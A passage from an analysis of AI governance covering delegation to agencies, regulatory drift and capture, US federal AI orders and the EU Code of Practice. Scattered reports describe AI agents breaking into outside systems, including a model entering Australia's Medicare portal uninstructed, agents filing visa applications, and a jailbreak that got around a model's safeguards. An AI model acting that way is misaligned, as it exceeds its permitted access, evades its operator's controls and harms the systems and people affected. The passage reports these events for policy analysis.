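Private auditors seem worth using where governments can't recruit quickly, but the state should take over the parts of the audit process that Gujarat's plants abused. It could collect the fees, assign the auditors, and have a small public team repeat some of their tests. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its AI safety office, so a levy to pay for audits would not be a big change. Illinois legislators have until January 2028 to add one before the first audits begin.

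## Why rules change between a law and its enforcement

Illinois requires AI auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, but someone has to decide which firms qualify. Legislatures leave many decisions like this to agencies, and the agencies' choices can alter what a law does. Political scientists and lawyers studied this problem long before anyone regulated AI, mostly in areas such as air pollution and job creation.

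### Delegation as a bargain

Delegation is when a legislature or president authorises an agency to fill in or carry out a rule. The legislature gains knowledge, because the agency can study the problem in detail and respond to new evidence, but loses some control, because the agency may want something different.

To simplify the trade-off, suppose legislators want developers to test each new AI model for exactly as long as necessary. Their best guess is eight weeks, but they expect to be wrong by about two weeks either way. The loss is the square of the error, so a two-week error is four times as bad as a one-week error. If the legislators write eight weeks into the statute, their expected loss equals their uncertainty, *s*², which is the average squared error, 2² = 4.

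An agency could investigate and set the period itself. Let *e* be the share of the uncertainty it can resolve, and *d* the distance between its goal and the legislature's. An agency that worries more about delaying products might always aim for one week less than the legislators would want, so *d* = 1. If they delegate, their expected loss is

*d*² + (1 − *e*) × *s*²

This is smaller than *s*², and delegation therefore pays, when

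*d*² < *e* × *s*²

With *s*² = 4 and *d* = 1, the legislators do better to rely on the agency only if it resolves more than a quarter of the uncertainty. If it resolves half, the loss is 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 4 if they keep their own guess. If it resolves only a tenth, the loss is 1 + 3.6 = 4.6.

Delegation therefore makes more sense when the missing information is in a company's files and the agency has the power to demand them. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to delegate. For example, nobody knows how long a frontier model needs testing, and if the science is unsettled, an agency may not be able to find out either.

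The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed fuller models of this kind, in which Congress delegates more when a policy's effects are uncertain and less when the agency's goals differ from its own. A legislature can also delegate within limits, such as by letting the agency choose a period of six to ten weeks. This limits the damage an agency with different goals can do, but it prevents the agency from requiring fourteen weeks even if the evidence supports it. California gave its officials almost no discretion under SB 53, while New York's new AI office can write whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act.

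### Why officials bother to learn

In many models of delegation, including Epstein and O'Halloran's, the agency already knows more than the legislature. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask where that knowledge comes from. Becoming an expert takes effort, and some of what an official learns, such as how her agency's records work, is of little use in any other job. If the government dismisses her or ignores her advice, she has wasted that effort.

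In their model, "zealots" care about policy and "slackers" care only about material rewards. The legislature decides how much discretion to give a new official. She decides whether to become an expert, sets policy within that discretion, and then either leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay. If she has become an expert and keeps her post, the legislature gives her at least as much discretion as before. Only zealots value discretion, so only they become experts and stay.

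The legislature would prefer expert slackers, who would carry out its wishes without an agenda of their own, but it can't offer them anything that would make learning worthwhile. Gailmard and Patty conclude that it can have "politicized competence or none at all". It gets no competence if jobs are too insecure, government pay is too low, learning takes too much effort, or officials' goals are too far from the legislature's. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that people who spend years studying catastrophic AI risk on a government salary will probably worry about it more than the average legislator.

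The model also implies a risk in California's seemingly sensible choice to withhold discretion from officials who know little about frontier models. Officials who can only recommend changes have less reason to learn, so the state may still lack experts when it needs them.

CAISI is a partial exception, because it has attracted respected specialists without having any authority over developers. This is probably because developers also want people who can test AI models, so specialists learn those skills without any promise of discretion. Gailmard and Patty accept that the wider job market rewards such portable skills. An AI agency may therefore find it harder to keep experts than to find people willing to become experts. Their model probably applies better to less portable knowledge, such as how to turn a test result into a rule that survives a lawsuit.

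### Agency drift

When an agency drifts from what those who made a law intended, the legislature can in principle correct it by passing another law. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) why this often fails even when everyone can see what the agency has done.

To apply their argument to the testing example, suppose the law currently requires no testing. The House of Representatives wants four weeks, the Senate eight and the president twelve, and they compromise on seven. The agency then requires only five. All three would have to agree to restore the seven weeks, but the House refuses because it prefers five. The agency can require anywhere between four and twelve weeks without being overruled, because any change would make at least one of the three worse off.

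If the agency required only two weeks, all three would want a longer period. But the House would accept at most six weeks, which is as far from its ideal of four as two is, so the three still couldn't agree to return to the original compromise.

Courts can upset a compromise in the same way. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the courts required the government to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress hadn't anticipated this and couldn't restore its earlier bargain. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly.

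### Remedies for drift

Since lawmakers can't count on correcting an agency afterwards, they try to constrain it beforehand. The three scholars' earlier article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987), distinguishes two kinds of control. One is oversight, in which politicians monitor officials and reward or punish them. The other is administrative procedure, the steps an agency must follow before it decides.

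Legislators can constrain an agency most directly by writing a precise statute, but this works only if they know what they want the agency to do. If they don't, they can require it to announce a proposal, invite comments, perhaps hold a hearing, and publish its evidence. These steps slow the agency down and make its plans public, which gives politicians time to object before the new rule takes effect and gains supporters.

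Legislators can also decide who bears the burden of proof. American law required drug companies to prove that a product was safe before selling it, but required regulators to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. Unclear evidence therefore kept drugs off the market but left chemicals on it. The EU put the burden on developers to prove that a model above its compute threshold is not among the most advanced.

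Monitoring an agency takes time, so politicians often rely on what political scientists call "fire alarms". Politicians make it easy for a law's intended beneficiaries to notice a problem and complain, and they investigate only when someone does.

Oversight that relies on complaints ("fire alarms") is likely to work badly for catastrophic AI risk. A developer will quickly notice if an agency is too strict, and its lawyers can complain. But the public can't easily tell if the agency is too lenient, because nothing may go wrong for years. Even Services Australia didn't learn that an OpenAI model had broken into its own portal until OpenAI sent it an email. Whistleblowers and independent researchers could raise some alarms on the public's behalf, though most researchers can't see inside the companies.

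Deadlines and reports help with a different problem, an agency that does nothing. SB 53, for example, requires yearly recommendations on its definitions, and SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for auditors. Legislators can tell whether the agency missed that deadline without understanding AI, but they will find it harder to judge whether the criteria are any good. A short deadline also leaves less time for consultation, one of the main ways of catching drift.

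Some evidence suggests that procedures don't always give politicians more control. The political scientist Neal Woods surveyed state administrators about requirements to analyse a rule's costs, risks or economic effects before adopting it. Where these requirements applied, administrators reported that elected officials had less influence over the rules, especially if a cost-benefit test was required. The survey measured perceptions, and other differences between agencies may explain part of the result. But a long technical analysis plausibly gives more influence to the people who can write and interpret it, and they are rarely legislators. If so, an AI law that required elaborate risk assessments could make politicians more dependent on the agency or on the developers.

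### When politicians change their minds

An agency can also depart from a law's original purpose because it follows the politicians now in charge. A later president or legislature may want something different and can replace the agency's head, cut its budget or give it new instructions. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle emphasised this problem in a commentary on the 1989 article. Scholars often call it "coalitional drift" because the coalition that passed the law has changed.

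The remedies for the two problems conflict. A president who can dismiss an agency's head at will can quickly remove one who ignores the law, but a later president can use the same power to abandon the law's purpose. Long fixed terms protect the original bargain against later politicians, but they also give officials more freedom to follow their own views.

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 reflected a change in what the president wanted, so tighter procedures at NIST wouldn't have prevented it. A statute would have been harder to undo, because Congress would have had to agree. This is part of the case for writing CAISI's role into law. But if that law also gave CAISI more independence, Congress would need some other way to notice if CAISI's staff pursued priorities that neither Congress nor the president shared.

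### Too many approvals

A programme may fail even if nobody is trying to change it. The best-known example is a federal effort in the late 1960s to reduce persistent unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes the effort as ambitious but undercut by problems in carrying it out. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973) examines what went wrong at the Economic Development Administration, the agency in charge.

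Their main explanation was "the complexity of joint action". *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the case, recounts that many different participants had to give approvals and then keep to what they had agreed. Each approval might be quite likely, but the programme needed nearly all of them.

If a programme needs 70 agreements, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is

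0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 2.8%

At 99% each, it is

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 49%

Even with nearly unanimous goodwill, the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

However, this calculation assumes that officials get only one attempt at each agreement and that every agreement is separate. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that persistent officials can ask again, and can combine several approvals into one package. If they get two independent attempts at each of the 70 agreements, the chance of success per agreement rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84%. If they instead combine the 70 into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the chance of getting all ten is about 60%. Early approvals may also make later ones more likely through a bandwagon effect.

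Bowen's reply makes the original arithmetic look too pessimistic, but her tactics have drawbacks. If each of 70 agreements has a 95% chance of success, officials should expect three or four refusals. New attempts that take three months each and happen one after another would add roughly ten months, a long time for a rule about frontier models. Bowen also discusses reducing the policy, which means dropping the parts people object to. An AI testing rule might get every approval it needs this way but lose its most important test.

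### Capture through information

In the usual account of regulatory capture, a regulated industry gains more from influencing a rule than any individual member of the public does. A developer that could save $50 million by weakening a testing requirement will pay for lawyers and lobbyists. The same requirement might be worth a few dollars a year to each citizen, and few people will write to an agency over that. The agency therefore hears mostly from the industry, and over time it may come to see the problem as the industry does, even if nobody takes a bribe.

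McCubbins and colleagues point out that an agency depends less on well-organised interests if it can produce its own information and pay for poorly organised groups to take part. An agency without the money to do this has to use the information others give it, which for frontier AI comes largely from developers.

Companies can also overwhelm an agency with information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture" in 2010. American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may reject the rule if they ignore an important one. Companies therefore have a reason to send a lot of material and little reason to make it short or easy to read. If five developers each sent 2,000 pages about a draft testing rule, an official who read 100 pages a day would need 100 working days to finish, and a small advocacy group would probably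 give up long before then.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about how industry might capture policy in the field. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Many also mentioned companies' control over the information policymakers receive. Interviews like these can show what informed people worry about, but not how often capture occurs.

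In terms of the delegation model, one-sided information can raise *e* and *d* together. Suppose an agency learns so much from developers that it resolves 80% of the uncertainty, but it also comes to share their view that testing should be two weeks shorter than the legislators would want. Their expected loss is then

2² + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8

This is worse than the loss of 4 from the legislators' own guess, even though the agency has become much better informed.

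A regulator can agree with industry without being captured, since developers are sometimes right and may be the only people who know that a proposed test doesn't work. An agency that accepted their claim without asking for the underlying results or seeking a second opinion would be more suspicious. Testing institutes such as AISI are useful because they can give regulators information that doesn't come through a developer's policy team.

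### The end of Chevron deference

Courts also affect how much freedom an agency has. From 1984 to 2024, American federal courts followed a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. They accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. The Department of Energy had authority to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable, so it upheld the rule.

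In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider an agency's expertise, but only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive. In the motor case, a judge would decide whether the best reading of "small" includes three horsepower, and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning.

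This matters for AI because federal agencies would often have to rely on old statutes. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase from 1938. If the commission said that releasing a poorly tested model was unfair, a developer could ask a court to decide afresh whether it was.

People who want little AI regulation generally have reason to welcome the end of *Chevron*. Shortly before the ruling, LawAI expected this to lead to fewer and less aggressive regulations. Critics of the modern administrative state, such as Justice Neil Gorsuch, believe this would mean smaller government, more economic growth and more individual freedom.

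Justice Elena Kagan cited AI during oral argument as an area where the government would need flexibility. Agencies usually have more technical expertise than judges and can respond to changes faster than Congress. Both advantages matter more for AI than for most subjects, because AI systems can develop capabilities that nobody expected when a statute was written.

Both sides probably overstate how consistently the decision favours weaker rules. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation, whether it is strict or lenient. In the original *Chevron* case, an environmental group challenged an interpretation it considered too favourable to industry, and lost. If a future agency read an AI safety law so narrowly that it covered almost nothing, opponents could overturn that reading in court more easily than under *Chevron*. The change may therefore limit some kinds of drift, though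 it gives more decisions to judges who may know even less about AI than the agency does.

Congress can still grant discretion explicitly. LawAI suggests that a law could authorise the Commerce Department to define "frontier model". A court would then ask only whether the definition fell within that authority. This is fairly simple, but legislators have to guess which terms will need updating. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, and state courts have their own rules on deference, so the decision doesn't directly limit New York's AI office.

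### Telling drift from other changes

An observer who finds that an agency isn't doing what a law or order originally required can compare four explanations:

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Open reversal | Someone with the authority to change the law, order or instructions did so publicly |
| Incapacity | The agency tried to comply, or would have, but lacked the staff, money, information or legal power |
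| Sensible correction | New evidence showed that the original approach was failing, and the agency explained the change and stayed within its authority |
| Agency drift | The agency could have complied, nobody with authority had changed its instructions, and the departure doesn't serve the rule's purpose |

Public records usually show whether a reversal occurred, so it is best to check for one first. Showing incapacity requires evidence about budgets and staff. Missed requirements alone don't show that an agency resisted them, and *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) attributes many of those it found at US agencies to thin resources and vague mandates. Correction is the hardest to distinguish from drift, especially if the new evidence came from the companies that benefited. Changes to the EU's code of practice raise the same difficulty.

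Some cases are hard to classify. In June 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. Incapacity is an unlikely explanation, since the testing reportedly continued. Agency drift doesn't explain it either, because the administration made the decision and no statute required CAISI to publish. The administration was entitled to reverse the practice, but it didn't do so openly.

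## How federal agencies in the United States carried out AI orders

Before the White House tried to control dangerous models, presidents and Congress gave federal agencies much simpler instructions about AI, such as publishing a plan by a certain date. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues checked how well agencies had followed three sets of instructions: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They read the texts line by line, listed 45 requirements, and searched for public evidence that agencies had met them. When the evidence was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

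According to the study's abstract, researchers could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, but the detailed results put the figure at about 27%. Agencies had failed to meet another seven requirements (16%), and the researchers couldn't tell whether agencies had met the remaining 26 (58%). If agencies had met all 26 without publishing any evidence, the true rate would be about 84%, so it could be anywhere from about 27% to 84%.

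Some of the unmet requirements were about expertise. By July 2022, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce, was supposed to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed, but it had done neither.

### The missing AI plans

The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI by May 2021. Each plan had to list the agency's legal authority over AI, the information it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering. By November 2022, only five of 41 agencies had published a plan. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security were among the 36 that had not.

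The five plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI in some way. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, and its plan also counted as published.

The study relied on public documents, so it would have missed a plan that an agency wrote but kept internal. This matters less for the AI plans than for other requirements, because agencies had to publish those plans. The list of agencies is a bigger problem, because nobody had said publicly which ones the requirement covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee, got no answer and drew up their own list. If some of the 41 agencies were exempt, the 88% figure is too high.

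Agencies also had to publish yearly inventories of the AI they used, and the researchers had firmer evidence on whether they did. An earlier survey had found AI in use at 49 agencies and sub-agencies, and 23 of those (47%) had published no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system, but secrecy is an unlikely explanation because the agency had a public website about the system.

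Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame vague instructions and a shortage of staff and expertise, but they don't rule out that agencies ignored orders they expected to be short-lived. President Trump signed the 2020 order a month after losing an election, so officials might reasonably have waited to see what the next president wanted.

### Better compliance two years later

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for parts of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and a related White House memorandum. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published the required compliance plans or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with 12% in the earlier study. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier study's 41 agencies included some small regulators, but the gap is too big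 for this to explain all of it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also checked 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and hiring and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

The White House had paid more attention this time, standardising where agencies published their inventories and tracking their progress on a public website. But the agencies' expertise had probably grown much less than their compliance. About 89% of publicly named chief AI officers already held another senior job, and only one agency had recruited its officer from outside government. About 65% of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Nine of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans explained how they would implement safeguards on generative AI.

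An agency can therefore publish a plan on time without becoming much better at judging AI. The improvement in compliance also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. If clear instructions and White House pressure raised compliance this much within two years, the original problem was probably due more to low priority than to a shortage of experts.

The two studies provide little direct evidence about catastrophic risk, because the duties concerned how agencies planned for AI and used it themselves. An official who can compile a list of her agency's software may not know how to test a frontier model, but it is still a bad sign that so many agencies struggled with the easier task.

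### The reporting rule that never became final

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, also addressed catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, very powerful models. The companies had to describe the training, their protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

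The order set interim thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It mainly addressed the possibility that officials might not know a model existed until its developer announced it, and it didn't limit what a company could build.

The Department of Commerce began demanding reports in early 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about safety and security.

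The proposal made the duty more precise but narrower. The order had called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which gave companies little idea of what to send or when. The proposal fixed that with a quarterly schedule, but it had no separate threshold for biological models. A model trained on DNA sequences using 10²⁴ operations would have been well above the order's interim threshold and far below the one in the proposal. This omission may have been important, because biological weapons were among the main dangers the order addressed. However, the order had required the department to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date.

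BIS took comments until October 2024 but didn't issue a final rule before President Trump took office. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further. The process had lasted less than fifteen months, and more than ten of them had passed before BIS published its proposal. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, since the new administration would probably have had to propose a repeal and invite comments first, but it would hardly have stopped a president determined to end the requirement.

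The revocation ended officials' only legal right to be told about large training runs in advance.

### The order of June 2026

Trump's own order on access to frontier models became weaker as the White House drafted it. Early drafts would reportedly have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, and one version would have made this mandatory. Trump called off a first signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June 2026 asks companies to provide access voluntarily for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

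The shorter period leaves less time to find weaknesses, fix them and test the fixes. If the first round of tests takes three weeks, little more than a week remains for fixes and retesting. The NSA is a sensible choice for cyberattacks, which it knows as well as anyone in government, but it has no comparable experience with pathogens.

The order also promised a framework explaining how the reviews work. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished it by early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a way to test models' hacking abilities. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the White House hasn't published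 the framework, although the framework itself isn't classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reviewed a draft.

| | Reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| When the government learns of a model | Before or during training | Up to 30 days before release |
| What it receives | Written information, including test results | Access to the model itself |
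| Which models qualify | Those above a published compute threshold | Those the NSA director selects, using classified thresholds |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force, with an unpublished framework |

The newer order is better in one way, because officials who can test a model don't have to take the developer's word for the results. But a company can decline the testing, and the order wouldn't have covered the internal model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

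### The case for keeping the framework secret

There are decent reasons to classify the benchmarks. If the test questions became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model would then score well because it had already seen them. Foreign governments might also learn from a published threshold which hacking skills worry the United States most.

These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. In September, a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were mostly left out of the preview. A small developer may therefore have to prepare for a review whose rules its largest competitors have already read.

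The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. CBS News noted on 10 September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. Public information about how the framework has been used comes from companies and leaks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

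Later that month, *ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, relayed a Politico report that helps show how voluntary the arrangement is. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies could refuse, but they risked annoying the White House. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute did test Astra before its release.

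The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. That is understandable if a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and banks use. But the United States, which has a much smaller testing centre, was delaying an ally whose centre has more staff and money, so both governments may know less about a model when it is released.

### Mythos and Fable

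On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version for the general public with extra safeguards. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that under the directive, any foreign person who used either model, inside or outside the United States, would need an export licence from BIS. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

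The government acted after what it called a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious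 activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first major use of export control law against AI models themselves rather than chips.

Export controls appeal to a government with little expertise because they already exist and officials can apply them in a day. They were a poor fit for this danger because the directive restricted only foreigners, and a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. The directive kept Fable away from American criminals only because Anthropic shut the model down completely, which also took it away from the people who were using it to fix their software.

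### Who decided

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, according to Transformer. But the decision came out of what Transformer calls a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with the company only after more senior officials had begun discussing what to do.

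These officials may have reached the right decision. A serious jailbreak in a model with Mythos's abilities would justify a pause, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish. But CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders can't check whether Amazon or Anthropic was right about how serious the jailbreak was.

The administration's other disputes with Anthropic make its motives harder to judge. In March the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued. These disputes don't show that the export ban was retaliation, but publishing a test result would have been the easiest way to dispel that suspicion.

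The administration took a softer approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House asked the company to limit the model's release to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", and Altman objected to the government picking customers. The administration later approved a wider release. No public account explains what evidence it relied on, and Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

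Within about a month, one company received a legal order and another received a request, with similar practical results. The government may have had good reasons to treat them differently, but a third developer would have learned very little from either case about how officials would treat its next model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

After AI agents broke into outside systems in several more incidents over the summer, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and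 the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October, or on 12 February if it began with the first meeting on 15 October.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the Force set up three committees at that meeting. Michael's committee deals with incident reports, Kupor's with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Sacks will lead a study of the risks. His background is in technology investment, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and none of the Force's four leaders comes from AI research. They could draw on CAISI's expertise, but it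 isn't clear from the Force's public plans how large a role CAISI's testers will have.

Clayton has spoken more firmly about developers' responsibility than the voluntary June order might suggest. On 17 October he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said the Force was considering a legal duty to report incidents, and gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said a company is responsible when its product does such things. The Force can't punish anyone itself, and Clayton expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to handle enforcement.

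The most useful federal document of these months came from three agencies rather than the Force. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. CAISI helped write them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's rules or security measures. The agencies also define a near miss.

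OpenAI had complained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and this definition largely provides one. It is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Medicare breach would probably count, since nobody had told the model to break in and the definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But companies have no federal duty to report control incidents, so for now the definition mostly helps those that want to report them voluntarily.

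By early December the Force had made some progress but produced nothing binding. Michael told a meeting on 12 November that work on national standards for incident reports was moving forward, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and similar businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law that protects companies that share such information was due to expire in December. The Justice Department had set up its own task force, which The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as the department's main point of contact with the Force. On 3 December CNA reported that officials had met the companies that signed the White House Accord and agreed dates for some of their commitments.

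Democratic critics such as Representative Lori Trahan say the Force lacks a lasting strategy and the backing of Congress. It is too early to judge the Force's recommendations, but the criticism about Congress already seems fair. A legal duty to report incidents would probably need a statute to last, since a president ended the previous federal reporting duty for developers by signing an order.

### Drift, incapacity or politics

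These episodes have different causes, and some have more than one:

| Change | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies missed AI plans and inventories before 2023 | Incapacity, with low priority | Instructions were vague and staff scarce, but compliance rose quickly under pressure |
| The 2024 proposal had no biological threshold | Unclear | The order let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions |
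| The reporting duty for developers ended | Political decision | A new president revoked the order |
| Access fell from 90 days to 30 and became voluntary | Political decision | The White House changed the text before Trump signed it |
| The framework stayed secret | Political decision | The White House controls publication |
| The government restricted and then released Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Political decision | Senior officials and advisers decided, with little input from CAISI |

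The missing biological threshold is the closest thing here to agency drift. But BIS may have wanted to start with a simple rule and add to it later, and because the order was revoked, there is no way to tell whether it would have added the threshold.

Agency drift is otherwise hard to find in this record, mainly because the agencies had little to decide. CAISI had no statute to depart from, and the president's advisers made the important decisions about models.

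The June 2026 order could be different, because it gives the NSA director real discretion over which models qualify for review. He could set the threshold so high that almost no model would be reviewed. Only people inside the government and a few large developers would be able to tell if he did, because the thresholds are classified, the framework is unpublished and companies don't have to say whether they took part.

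## How AI rules changed in the European Union and China

The thresholds for US model reviews are classified, but the European Union published successive drafts of its rules for the most capable AI models and explained why each version changed. Readers can therefore trace one duty from the statute to its enforcement. Chinese officials explain much less about their decisions, but in 2023 they published a strict draft of their generative AI rules and then a much looser final text.

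### A duty without details

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are mostly models trained with more compute than the Act's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights, but only counts risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale.

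The legislators left it to a code of practice to set out which risks a developer must assess, who should do the testing and how much risk is too much. Developers can use the code to show compliance until there is a formal European standard. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither the code nor a later standard has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

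### Borrowed experts on a short schedule

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 outside chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code of Practice. It chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Few regulators could have hired this group as permanent staff. It included Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung, who had both written about how little governments know about frontier models.

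An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and advocacy groups joined four working groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, where they had an extra chance to explain what was practical and argue for lighter duties.

Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the European Commission published the second draft three weeks later, on 19 December. The chairs had received 354 submissions, so they would have needed to read about 17 a day while rewriting the text. In the second draft, they admitted that there had been "insufficient time" to produce a more detailed proposal. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage wrote that the drafts were becoming more specific and coherent but called the schedule "insane".

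The chairs finished in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Two provisions had changed substantially by then:

| Text | Outside evaluation before release | Risks that developers must assess |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | All systemic risks, without a list |
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent testing of every covered model | Six named risks, including large-scale discrimination |
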